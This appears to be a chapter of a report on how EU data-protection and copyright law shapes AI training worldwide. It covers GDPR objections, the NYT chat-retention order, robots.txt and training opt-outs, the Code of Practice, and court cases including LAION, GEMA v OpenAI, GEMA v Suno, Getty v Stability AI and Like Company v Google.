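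The order applied to users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and to businesses that used OpenAI's programming interface (API). It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu versions, or API customers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their data, according to an OpenAI explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Willison thought the order would put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, because paying customers could move to a provider still able to keep its promises to delete data.

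At first the order made no exception for Europeans, although the GDPR bars companies from keeping personal data longer than necessary and gives people a right to have it erased. The GDPR makes an exception for data that a company needs for legal claims. But under the GDPR, a foreign court's order to transfer or disclose personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, though other GDPR grounds for a transfer may still apply. It was therefore unclear whether OpenAI could lawfully keep a deleted chat from Paris for a trial in New York.

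OpenAI's obligation to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. According to its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the company also no longer had to keep any conversations from the EEA, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The Times still wanted it to retain a set of data from April to September 2025. A chat that a user in Toronto deleted in June could therefore stay on OpenAI's servers, while the company was free to erase one from Lyon. Privacy law is the most likely reason for the exemption, because the exempt territories match the GDPR and its close British and Swiss equivalents, and nothing in the copyright claim depends on where a chat came from.

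The dispute then moved from keeping chats to handing them over. In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (November 2025), OpenAI objected to a demand for 20 million conversations. The judge ordered the company to hand over the conversations with identifying details removed. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argued in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that cared about privacy would not collect so much data. A short retention period for users everywhere would reduce what an American court can demand, so it might benefit a lab even if no foreign regulator required it. But the lab has to adopt it before anyone sues, because deleting relevant records during a lawsuit can count as destroying evidence.

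### Europeans in other people's data

Account-based rules apply to a person's own account, but posts and messages that other people write can also contain that person's data. For example, Facebook might hold 1,000 public posts about a woman in Lyon, of which she wrote 700, friends in the EEA wrote 200 and friends in Canada wrote 100. If she objects, Meta leaves out her 700 posts and may still train on the other 300. If Meta excluded every account in the EEA, as X did for a few months of posts, the 100 Canadian posts would remain. Newspapers, public records and websites that mention her can also enter the training data through web scraping. Pesch notes that Meta's privacy policy mentions information from third parties as a further source.

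Excluding European accounts from training doesn't give Europeans a different model, so people in France use a Grok that Americans' posts helped to train. If Meta is right that it needs Europeans' posts to adapt its assistant to their languages and customs, the main practical drawback of leaving those posts out may be an assistant that serves Europeans less well. A user's objection to training has no effect on weights that a lab has already published.

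AI agents make the problem of third parties much larger, because an agent that can read a user's email has access to messages from everyone who writes to that user. In November 2026, X suspended its use of information that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people, after the Irish regulator asked the company to stop training models on that information. This account comes from EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relied on reporting by POLITICO.

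On 4 December the Data Protection Commission announced wider commitments from companies in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026). Several companies that had planned to train models on data their agents extracted from private messages promised not to. The regulator said that such training does not comply with the GDPR. Some companies also agreed not to train on sensitive data, such as health information, and talks on that continue.

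The regulator did not name the companies or say which users the promises cover. Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* describes them as applying in Europe. If they cover only European accounts, an AI agent working for someone in Boston could still read an email from Dublin, and its developer could still train on it. To protect the sender, the company would have to identify Europeans in other people's inboxes, which is difficult, or stop training on private messages everywhere. D is high for this kind of data, so a worldwide standard is more likely than it was for public posts.

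### The Digital Omnibus proposal

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. One amendment would state in the GDPR that a company may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, unless another law requires consent or people's interests outweigh the company's. Under Opinion 28/2024, legitimate interests can already justify training, but a regulation would bind courts as well as guide regulators. Another amendment would allow some sensitive data to remain in a training set if the company had tried to keep them out and removing them would take disproportionate effort. This would write into legislation a result close to the one the Cologne judges reached through the search engine case.

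The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on the text before it becomes law, and either may amend it. The Commission's version would make training on Europeans' data less risky for labs, which would lower C, the cost of complying in Europe. Regional differences would remain, because the Commission's version would give people in Europe an unconditional right to object to the use of their data for AI.

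## Copyright opt-outs and web crawlers

EU copyright law leaves it to a web page's owner to object to AI training. Most owners who object do so in robots.txt, a short text file on their website that crawlers can read before they copy anything. A crawler reads the same file whether it runs in Virginia or Frankfurt, and web pages, unlike users' posts, do not come with an account that shows a country. A European rule about copying can therefore change what a lab trains on for users everywhere.

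### What Article 4 permits

The EU's 2019 copyright directive created two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 lets research organisations and institutions such as libraries copy works for scientific research, and copyright owners cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone copy works for mining, including for profit, unless the owner has opted out.

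Anyone relying on Article 4 must have lawful access to the work and may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. To opt out, the rightsholder must have "expressly reserved" the right "in an appropriate manner", wording that Gauci examines in *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code*. For works online, the article gives machine-readable means as an example. According to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede an EU law's articles, these can include metadata and a website's terms and conditions. The recital has caused trouble because people write terms and conditions for human readers, not software.

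In the EU, a lab needs the copyright owner's permission to copy a work if the owner has validly opted out. Otherwise, the lab can copy it without paying.

Some scholars doubt that Article 4 covers generative AI. They point out that training a chatbot copies far more than older kinds of mining did, and that the chatbot may then compete with the works it learned from. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, disagrees in Verfassungsblog's *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (2025). He thinks training plainly fits the definition of text and data mining, because it is automated, analyses text and data, and generates information in the form of the model's weights. He takes the competition problem seriously but would solve it by making AI companies pay creators, for example through a levy. Courts have so far agreed with him on the definition, although the Munich court in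 GEMA's case against OpenAI refused to extend the exception to songs that a model had memorised.

### The LAION case

LAION, a German non-profit association, published a dataset of 5.85 billion links to images, each paired with a description. Developers trained image generators on it. To build the dataset, LAION downloaded images and used software to check that each description matched its picture. One of the images was a photograph by Robert Kneschke, which LAION took from the website of a stock photo agency. According to CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, the agency's terms said visitors may not use "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access the site or its content. Kneschke sued LAION in Hamburg.

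The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim on 27 September 2024. It held that LAION was doing scientific research, for which no opt-out exists, so the agency's terms did not affect the result. The judges added that an opt-out in plain language would probably count as machine-readable. They reasoned that AI developers already had software that could understand ordinary sentences, and that it would be odd to let them build it but not expect them to use it to read a website's terms.

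On 10 December 2025 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal but disagreed with the lower court about opt-outs written in plain language. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* reports that the court again accepted the research exception. According to Taylor Wessing, the judges held that LAION could also rely on the general exception. The agency's terms were broad enough to cover LAION's download without mentioning data mining, but they failed because an opt-out must be "machine-actionable", meaning that software can act on it and not merely load the text. The owner has to prove that the opt-out was valid, and Kneschke had to prove this for 2021, when LAION downloaded the picture and language models were much weaker.

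The last point limits how far the ruling applies to newer models. A crawler can now pass a website's terms to a language model for a fraction of a cent, so a photographer who sues over a copy made in 2026 might win with the same wording in the website's terms.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing on Kneschke's further appeal for 3 September 2026, according to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). On 9 September, *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) reported that the judges were poised to send the case to the EU's Court of Justice, with questions about machine-readable opt-outs and the research exception. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of the German court's decision. If the German court does refer the case, the EU court will probably take more than a year to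 answer.

Courts elsewhere have also been strict about the form of an opt-out.

| Court | Date | How the owner objected | Did it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg Regional Court (LAION) | September 2024 | Plain-language terms of use | Probably, in a remark that did not affect the result |
| Amsterdam District Court (HowardsHome) | 2024 | A robots.txt file that named only some AI crawlers | No |
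| Danish court, preliminary ruling (BoligPortal) | October 2025 | Plain-language statement in the website's HTML code | Yes |
| Hamburg Higher Regional Court (LAION) | December 2025 | The same terms as in the first LAION ruling | No |
| Danish appeal court (BoligPortal) | May 2026 | The same statement as in the preliminary ruling | No |

In an opinion of 3 November 2026 in Like Company's case against Google, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar of the EU's Court of Justice accepted robots.txt as a way to opt out and said that plain-language terms of use could also suffice if current crawlers interpret them reliably, according to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026). The validity of a plain-language opt-out would then depend on what crawlers could interpret when the lab copied the page. A lab that obeys only robots.txt is safe under the earlier Hamburg appeal ruling, but not necessarily under Szpunar's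 test.

### How the AI Act extends the rule abroad

Article 4 of the EU's Copyright Directive does not apply to copying in the United States, where American labs do most of their training. The EU's AI Act instead regulates the sale of the model. Article 53(1)(c) of the Act requires providers to have a copyright policy that identifies and respects Article 4 opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". According to Recital 106, this applies wherever the copying for training took place, so that no provider gains a competitive advantage in the EU by training under weaker copyright rules.

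Critics of this arrangement have a serious legal argument that a recital cannot create a duty that the article lacks. Recitals can help judges interpret articles, but they are not binding. Article 53 mentions only a policy for complying with EU copyright law. If that law does not govern copying in Iowa, a lab could argue that its policy need not cover copying there.

Rosati also makes the opposing argument, that the duty depends on offering the model in Europe. The EU sets similar conditions on many imports. For example, a toy made abroad has to meet European safety rules before a shop in Lyon can sell it. The wording of Article 53 also supports this reading. A duty that covered only training in Europe would hardly affect the largest providers, and legislators are unlikely to have written it for the few labs that train there. This reading seems stronger, but the Court of Justice has not ruled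 on it.

It is hard to prove that a lab ignored an opt-out. The Act requires labs to have a copyright policy, but under Recital 108 the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, should not check training data work by work. A website owner who suspects a breach can, as Szpunar recommends, look at the summary of training data that each provider must publish. But the Commission's template asks large providers to list only the top 10% of domains by amount of content collected. If a lab collected pages from two million domains, its summary would name 200,000 of them, and the owner of a small blog would probably not find it there. The Act also gives copyright owners no right to sue a lab or lodge a formal complaint.

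Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order its provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Enforcement will normally begin with requests for information, which the Commission does not have to publish, so a lab may be answering questions without outsiders knowing.

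### The Code of Practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that gives providers an accepted way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to:

- write, update and follow a copyright policy, and put someone in charge of it
- copy only lawfully accessible material when crawling the web, which means not bypassing paywalls and leaving out sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent, large-scale infringers
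- use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, and respect other widely adopted machine-readable opt-outs
- take steps to stop their models from producing infringing copies, and forbid infringing uses in their terms
- name a contact for copyright owners and handle their complaints

The promise about crawlers covers those a signatory runs itself and those other companies run on its behalf. A draft also included a provision for signatories to check how third parties had collected the datasets they supplied, but the final version left it out.

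Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright part an overreach. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Article 53 still applies to both companies, so they have to show by other means that their copyright policies are adequate. The Commission has said that companies that have not signed the code may receive more requests for information.

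### What happens when a news site blocks a crawler

Suppose that a newspaper wants to stay in Google's search results but keep its articles out of AI training. It puts this file at examplenews.com/robots.txt:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data, requests a site's robots.txt file before it fetches any articles and looks for the rules listed under its own name. When two rules fit an address, the longer one applies. For example, if a site blocks "/" but allows "/press/", GPTBot skips an article at /politics/election because it matches only the first rule. A page at /press/launch matches both rules, and GPTBot may copy it because "/press/" is longer. The EFF, an American digital rights group, published similar instructions for blocking GPTBot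 from a single folder.

Google-Extended is a name that sites can list in robots.txt, not a separate crawler. Google collects pages with its ordinary crawlers and checks the rules under this name to decide whether it may train its Gemini models on those pages. According to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*, the setting does not affect a site's place in Google Search.

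Crawlers that find no group under their own name follow the one marked with an asterisk. Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot would therefore collect everything except the drafts. Common Crawl is a non-profit that has published copies of much of the web since 2008. The newspaper may think it has opted out of AI training when it has opted out with only two companies. The Amsterdam court rejected an opt-out for this reason.

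In a hypothetical example, the newspaper had published 200,000 articles before it added the file, and GPTBot had already copied 150,000 of them. The block does not delete those copies or change a model that OpenAI trained on them. The following year, the newspaper publishes 20,000 articles and GPTBot copies none. But Common Crawl collects 8,000, and other websites repost 3,000, of which 1,000 are also in Common Crawl. OpenAI could therefore still obtain 8,000 + 3,000 − 1,000 = 10,000 new articles without visiting the site. If the newspaper had also blocked CCBot, the number would fall to 3,000.

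Common Crawl is a particular worry because removing old pages from it is difficult. Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2025 that publishers had asked for their articles to be removed, but the archives still contained them. Common Crawl's director told him that the file format was designed to be permanent. In a position paper, OpenAI called robots.txt "an incomplete solution" because many creators do not control the sites where their work appears. A photographer like Kneschke, for example, depends on the stock agency to write the file.

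The file also cannot block a crawler. The internet standard for robots.txt, published in 2022, states that the file's rules are not a form of access control. A crawler that ignores them can still get the page unless the newspaper blocks it at the network level.

### Why the opt-out has worldwide effect

A robots.txt file cannot limit its rules to a particular country or legal system. As with ANI's website, any content GPTBot skips is missing for users everywhere, including in countries where the law would have allowed copying it.

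A lab would save very little by honouring opt-outs only where European law protects the owner. An Ohio newspaper also holds copyright in Germany under the Berne Convention, so its robots.txt file can be a valid reservation under Article 4 even if the publisher does not know about the directive. The lab would also need a second model for Europe in every generation, so D is very large.

L, the loss from applying the rule everywhere, depends on how many owners object. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined about 14,000 web domains and found that, within a year, robots.txt had put about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used training dataset, off limits to AI crawlers. The figure was more than 28% for the most important and best-maintained sources. Losing one newspaper has almost no effect on a lab, but losing a quarter of the best sources is serious enough to give it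 a reason to buy licences or look for copies elsewhere.

### How many sites opt out, and which crawlers obey

Blocking AI crawlers is common among news publishers and rare on the rest of the web. BuzzStream, a marketing software company, checked the robots.txt files of 100 leading British and American news sites around the end of 2025. Of these sites, 79 blocked at least one crawler that collects training data and 62 blocked GPTBot. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, found a robots.txt file on 3,816 of the 10,000 most popular domains in June 2025. About 8% of those files (312) blocked GPTBot completely or in part.

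These counts cover only robots.txt. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from IPTC, the news industry's standards body, lists at least ten technical ways to refuse training, including labels inside image files. It also warns that one publisher's signals sometimes conflict. A publisher could therefore opt out in a way that BuzzStream did not count and a lab's crawler does not read.

In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues tested whether web crawlers obey robots.txt rules. They changed the rules on their university's websites and observed 130 self-identified crawlers over 40 days. Crawlers obeyed less often as the rules became stricter, and those that feed AI search tools rarely checked the file at all. A university site may attract different crawlers from a newspaper's, but the researchers controlled the rules, which is an advantage over most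 data on this subject.

TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI crawlers for access, reported that 13.26% of AI crawler requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024. TollBit benefits if publishers believe that robots.txt is failing, and its figure combines training crawlers with programs that fetch a page when a user asks a question. Some companies argue that robots.txt should not apply to these programs, because a person asked for the page.

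A test by Cloudflare in August 2025 shows how differently AI companies can treat sites that bar crawlers. Its engineers set up new websites that nobody had linked to, barred all crawlers, and asked AI search tools about the contents. ChatGPT fetched the robots.txt file and stopped. Perplexity, according to Cloudflare, fetched the pages with a crawler disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity disputed this. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers, so it also has an interest in the dispute, but it published its method.

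*Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the crawlers of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests in the 30 days before 10 November 2026 to more than 50 publishers' sites that the firm ScalePost monitors. Only 0.15% of the requests, or about 1.5 million, were for robots.txt, which is roughly 1,000 per site per day. The standard lets a crawler reuse its copy of the file for up to 24 hours, so a few checks a day would be enough for each crawler. The low share is therefore probably not alarming, and mainly reflects how many pages the crawlers collected. However, the average could hide a crawler that never checks, and the figure does not show whether the crawlers followed the rules they read.

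### One signal for four labs

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a shared opt-out. Instead of naming each company's crawler, a site names the purpose:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

Kevin Kelley of Anthropic proposed the format in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The format keeps the grammar of robots.txt, so existing crawlers need little modification. The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, where a working group has been writing its own rules for AI preferences since early 2025. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, thinks the format could become the standard anyway, because the companies behind it account for nearly the whole web search market.

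By the end of October, none of the four companies (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic) had said that it was already obeying the opt-out signal. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google plans to follow early that year, while OpenAI promised to start in the "coming months" and Anthropic had begun the work without giving a date. Meta has not committed to the signal, although a spokesman said that it supports publishers' ability to express their preferences.

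With the new signal, the newspaper in the example would no longer have to keep track of every new crawler's name, and it would have a good answer to the Amsterdam court's objection, but it would still have no protection against copies in Common Crawl. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that manages advertising for websites, told the trade publication Digiday that the signal was "window dressing" because the companies have not promised to stop buying data from other scrapers. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, objected that the draft treats training as permitted unless a site refuses. Article 4 has the same default, so his objection is partly to European law.

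### Why labs honour opt-outs

AI labs may have had reasons other than European law to offer these opt-outs. OpenAI published instructions for blocking GPTBot in August 2023, and Google introduced Google-Extended the next month, before the EU had agreed on the AI Act. Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive was already in force, but authors had also begun suing OpenAI in the United States, and OpenAI had just signed a licence with the Associated Press.

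American law also gives labs a reason to offer an opt-out. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a federal court in Nevada rejected an author's complaint that Google displayed stored copies of his web pages. The author knew that a tag would have prevented this and chose not to use it, which the judge treated as permission. A lab could argue that a newspaper that left GPTBot unblocked also gave permission. But American law gives labs much less reason to honor an opt-out. In December 2025, a New York judge compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign and dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI, by ignoring the file, had broken the law against bypassing technical protections.

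Licensing gives labs another reason to honor opt-outs. A publisher can sell its archive only if the buyer cannot take it for free, and a lab that ignored a publisher's block would have a harder time negotiating a contract with that publisher. *Wired* reported in 2024 that several publishers had unblocked GPTBot after making deals with OpenAI, which suggests that they used the block as a bargaining tool.

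American copyright owners have sued Meta as well as the four companies that backed the shared signal, so lawsuits alone do not explain why Meta did not back it. The Code of Practice is a better explanation, since all four signed it and Meta refused. This is only weak evidence that the code influenced them, because a company that already meant to honour opt-outs would also find the code easier to sign. Cooper describes a more direct link, writing that the drafting of the code helped to prompt the IETF's work on AI preferences, from which Kelley's proposal takes its definition of training.

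OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the signal a "voluntary effort" and does not mention European law. OpenAI had made an earlier voluntary promise in May 2024, when it announced Media Manager, a tool that would let creators exclude their works from training wherever copies appeared. Seven months later it had not delivered the tool. TechCrunch's reporting, quoted in *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025), suggests that staff never saw it as a priority. Media Manager would have been far harder to build than a rule for a crawler, so difficulty may explain the different outcomes as well as the law does.

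Britain offers a clearer case, though it concerns search answers rather than training. Its competition authority consulted on new rules for Google Search and had imposed a binding requirement by June 2026. Engadget's *Google will allow websites to exclude themselves from AI search results* reports that Google introduced a setting that lets websites keep their pages out of its AI-generated search answers, and tested it with a small group of British site owners before a planned worldwide release. Testing in Britain first suggests that the regulator prompted the change, and the planned worldwide release suggests that Google did not think a separate British version was worth keeping.

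If American courts finally decide that training on web pages is fair use, the American explanation for training opt-outs predicts that labs will be less likely to respect robots.txt files, because they will have less to gain from it in the United States. The European explanation predicts that labs will keep skipping the same pages unless they train a separate European model, because they will still need a copyright policy to sell their models in Europe.

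## Copyright rulings on training and memorised works

A publisher's opt-out affects what crawlers copy next, but not works that a lab has already copied and that its model can now reproduce. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich disagreed on whether a model's weights are a copy of the works it was trained on. If only the copying for training counts, a lab that trains in the United States faces little risk under European copyright law, but if the weights can also be a copy, the lab may infringe in every country where it stores them.

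### How a model comes to contain a work

A language model writes one token at a time, and a token may be a whole word or part of one. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and training raises the probability of the tokens that came next in the data. An article that appears once barely changes the model's weights, but the lyrics of a hit song appear on thousands of pages, so the model can learn them almost word for word. Engineers and lawyers call this memorisation.

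If a model gives each correct next word of a 200-word lyric a probability of 99.9%, the chance that it recites the whole lyric without a mistake is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. For text it has not memorised, the correct word might have a probability of 30%, and the chance of getting even 20 words in a row right is about 1 in 29 billion. A long exact match is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, even if nobody can locate the lyric in the model's weights.

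Stability AI trained early versions of Stable Diffusion, its image generator, on roughly two billion images, but the model files were only about four gigabytes. That is about two bytes per image, far too little to store them all. Still, in 2023 researchers led by Nicholas Carlini extracted about 100 training images from the model almost unchanged, mostly ones that appeared many times in the data. Because the same weights can contain some works and not others, a court needs evidence about each work.

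### Getty Images v Stability AI

By the end of its London trial against Stability AI, Getty had dropped its claims about the training of Stable Diffusion, which had taken place abroad, and about the images the model produced. Its main remaining copyright claim concerned imports. Under British law, a company can infringe copyright by importing or distributing an "infringing copy", which includes an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article and that Stability AI had imported or distributed it by offering it to people in Britain.

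Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this on 4 November 2025. She accepted that an article can be intangible, so a file in the cloud could qualify, but held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work. Getty did not claim that the weights stored its photographs, and the judge rejected its argument that copying during training was enough. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, because some early versions of the model had produced images with Getty's watermarks. In December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal on the import question.

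Unless Getty wins that appeal, Stability AI does not have to change anything in Britain on copyright grounds. If Getty wins, Stability AI could comply by blocking access to the model in Britain, since the claim depends on importing or distributing it there. The block would have to cover downloads of the weights, and it would not affect copies that people already have.

### GEMA v OpenAI

A week after the London judgment, on 11 November 2025, Munich Regional Court I decided GEMA's claim over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". With web search switched off, ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics largely correctly in response to short, simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, held only statistical patterns and that users were responsible for what they asked the chatbot to write.

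The court disagreed on both points. It held that a model contains a copy of a work if its weights fix the work in a form that can be made perceptible again by technical means. It ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics in its models and reproducing them in answers, to disclose how it had used them, and to pay damages. The court refused OpenAI's request for six months to adapt. According to GEMA, OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court.

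The London court reached a different result partly because the evidence was different. GEMA could show that the models reproduced particular works, while Getty's case did not depend on the weights containing its pictures. The courts also applied different statutes. On similar facts, an English judge might also find that a model contained a copy, but the reasoning in Getty's case does not show that she would.

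OpenAI could limit this order's effect to Germany by filtering lyrics out of answers to German users and keeping weights that contain the nine songs off German servers. Moving the weights to Dublin would comply with the order, but an Irish court could reach the same conclusion about them, since EU law defines the reproduction right in much the same way for all member states.

### The Suno order, part by part

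The same Munich chamber decided GEMA's case against Suno, so the two judgments are not independent confirmation of each other. GEMA sued in January 2025 over melodies, harmonies and rhythms rather than lyrics. Suno accepted that it had trained on the songs and saved them from YouTube by "stream-ripping", which bypasses a technical protection called the rolling cipher.

GEMA prompted Suno with the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, but gave no instruction about the melody. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that GEMA had to repeat the prompt between four and 176 times, depending on the song, to get the outputs it used in court. The judges concluded that the outputs' matches with the original songs were too long and complex to be chance, so the songs had to be in the weights of versions 3.5 and 4.

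Suno relied on the EU exception for text and data mining. The court held that the exception covers the preparatory work of extracting songs and converting them into a machine-readable format. It does not cover songs that stay in the weights, because storing them is no longer a step in analysing them. The exception also requires lawful access, which a company that has bypassed the rolling cipher does not have. A lab that buys its training data would meet that requirement, but the exception still would not cover songs that stay in its model's weights.

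The court's four prohibitions call for different fixes.

| What Suno must stop | Would an output filter be enough? | Would a German block be enough? | Would retraining without the songs be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the songs in the US to train a music model | No | No | Yes, if every later training run also leaves them out |
| Storing the songs in the model in Germany | No | Only if Suno also moves the weights off German servers | Yes |
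| Offering a model that contains the songs in Germany | Probably not | Yes, if the block is effective | Yes |
| Producing infringing versions of the songs | Yes, if it is reliable | Yes | Very probably |

A filter could have stopped every prompt that GEMA used, because each contained the original lyrics and text is easy to compare. Recognising a melody in a new recording is harder, and each one the filter misses could bring a penalty. A filter also makes memorisation harder to prove, which lowers p, the chance of a penalty for the stored copy in the earlier algebra.

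Commentators disagree about the prohibition on offering the model. The blog TechnoLlama, by the copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz, says that GEMA lost its claim about merely offering the model, while Morrison Foerster says that offering it was an infringement. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) probably explains the difference. GEMA's claim based on the right to make works available failed, because a user who may need 176 attempts cannot get the song at a time of their choosing, but its claim based on a more general right to communicate works to the public succeeded. Suno therefore has to keep a model containing the six songs away from German users, and a filter does not remove them from the model.

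Retraining without the songs would satisfy the whole order. Suno released newer versions of its model while the case was running, so it could leave the songs out of the next one without an extra training run. It would still have to find and remove every recording of them, including covers and live versions, because the case concerns compositions. GEMA says the dataset contained millions of recordings.

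Suno would lose very little by leaving out six songs, but the loss would grow quickly if GEMA made the same claim for many more. GEMA represents more than 100,000 members in Germany and over two million rights owners worldwide. A music model trained without any of their work would probably be much worse, which would give Suno a strong reason to buy a licence.

### How a German court came to reject American fair use

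A court at the place of an infringement can normally judge only what happened in its own country, which would have left out Suno's copying in America. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *German Court Decides U.S. Copyright Claims* explains how the Munich court could hear the American part of the case with the German part. Section 131 of Germany's law on collecting societies lets a society bring all its claims against one infringer before a single court, and the judges read this domestic rule as also giving them international jurisdiction.

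The judges applied American law to the training copies under Rome II. *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI* (Poesen, 2025) starts from the same rule. The judges declined to appoint an expert and researched American law themselves, partly in the library of Munich's Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition. American law takes up 31 of the judgment's 137 pages.

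The court found all four fair use factors against Suno:

- **Purpose of the use.** Suno's outputs closely resembled the originals, so the court did not regard the use as transformative, the American term for adding a new purpose or character. It also treated bypassing the rolling cipher as evidence of bad faith.
- **Nature of the work.** The outputs drew on the creative parts of the songs, not on facts or ideas.
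- **Amount used.** The copies were not a hidden intermediate step, because parts of the songs reached the public through the outputs.
- **Effect on the market.** The court found that Suno's music could replace the originals, and pointed to YouTube tutorials on using Suno to make covers of famous songs. It was for Suno to prove that it did no harm, and Suno had not.

American judges had recently sided with Anthropic and Meta on training. The Munich court distinguished those cases because nobody had shown in them that the models produced close copies of the claimants' works. It noted that the judge in Anthropic's case had said infringing outputs would have changed the result. This is a fair reading of the American decisions, but a lower court's comment on a case it did not have to decide is weak support for such a firm conclusion.

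Guadamuz finds the fair use reasoning well made but objects to the order that follows from it, because he doubts that a German court should order an American company to stop doing something in America that may be lawful there. He does not expect this part of the ruling to survive, or an American court to enforce it. The record companies have sued Suno in the United States. If an American judge found the training to be fair use, the German order would still forbid Suno to copy the six songs in Massachusetts, where it is based.

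The court can reasonably reply that it applied the law of the place where the copying happened and did not apply German law abroad. Its remedies are harder to defend on that basis. American claimants get information about an infringer's sales through discovery, which German procedure lacks, so the court adapted a German good-faith rule to make Suno disclose its use since July 2023, giving GEMA a German remedy for an American right. GEMA will probably enforce the order through Suno's German business, because copying inside a data centre in another country is very hard to detect.

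Guadamuz thinks courts should distrust claimants who push a model until it produces a copy, because few people would use Suno to hear "Rasputin". The repetition matters less for whether the song is in the weights, because even a rare copy can prove storage without proving much damage. If 1% of outputs contain a recognisable copy, 176 attempts have an 83% chance of producing at least one, while an ordinary user who tries once has a 1% chance. Morrison Foerster expects the court's view of the prompts as simple and open-ended to be a focus of the appeal.

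### What carries over to frontier labs

Suno makes only music, and the court treated it as a substitute for the songs it learned from. A general chatbot competes less directly with any one song or novel, which would help a frontier lab on the fourth fair use factor, market effect. Suno also admitted which songs it had used. Frontier labs rarely disclose their training data, so a claimant usually has to prove copying from outputs or, in America, through discovery.

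The German-law part applies to them almost completely, because the court had already used the same reasoning against ChatGPT. The court also rejected defences that any lab might raise. Meeting the AI Act's copyright duties does not replace a licence, and the Code of Practice itself states that following it does not amount to compliance with copyright law. The EU's exemption for hosts of other people's content did not protect Suno, because the court regarded the outputs as Suno's own information.

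The American part applies to fewer cases because, as Bristows points out, the special forum is open to collecting societies but not to publishers or record labels. A German newspaper could not use it to sue OpenAI in Munich over training done in America. VG Wort, the German collecting society for writers, might be able to if its members have given it the necessary rights.

### Like Company v Google

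The first generative AI case before the EU's Court of Justice comes from Hungary. Like Company, which runs news websites funded by advertising, says that Google's chatbot, first called Bard and now Gemini, used its articles between June 2023 and May 2024. Like Company relies on a right that EU law gives press publishers over online uses of their publications, and does not claim copyright in the articles.

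Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. Some accounts date it to September because the Court originally planned it for then. The IP Helpdesk (2026), an EU advice service, gave 3 September as the expected date after the hearing in March. The opinion does not bind the judges, who then began deliberating. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* still listed the case as under deliberation in late November.

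Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the two questions about training because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on these articles. He answered them anyway in case the judges disagree. In his view, the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works. Cornelißen adds that Szpunar excludes from the exception material from pirate sites and material that a lab obtains by bypassing technical protection.

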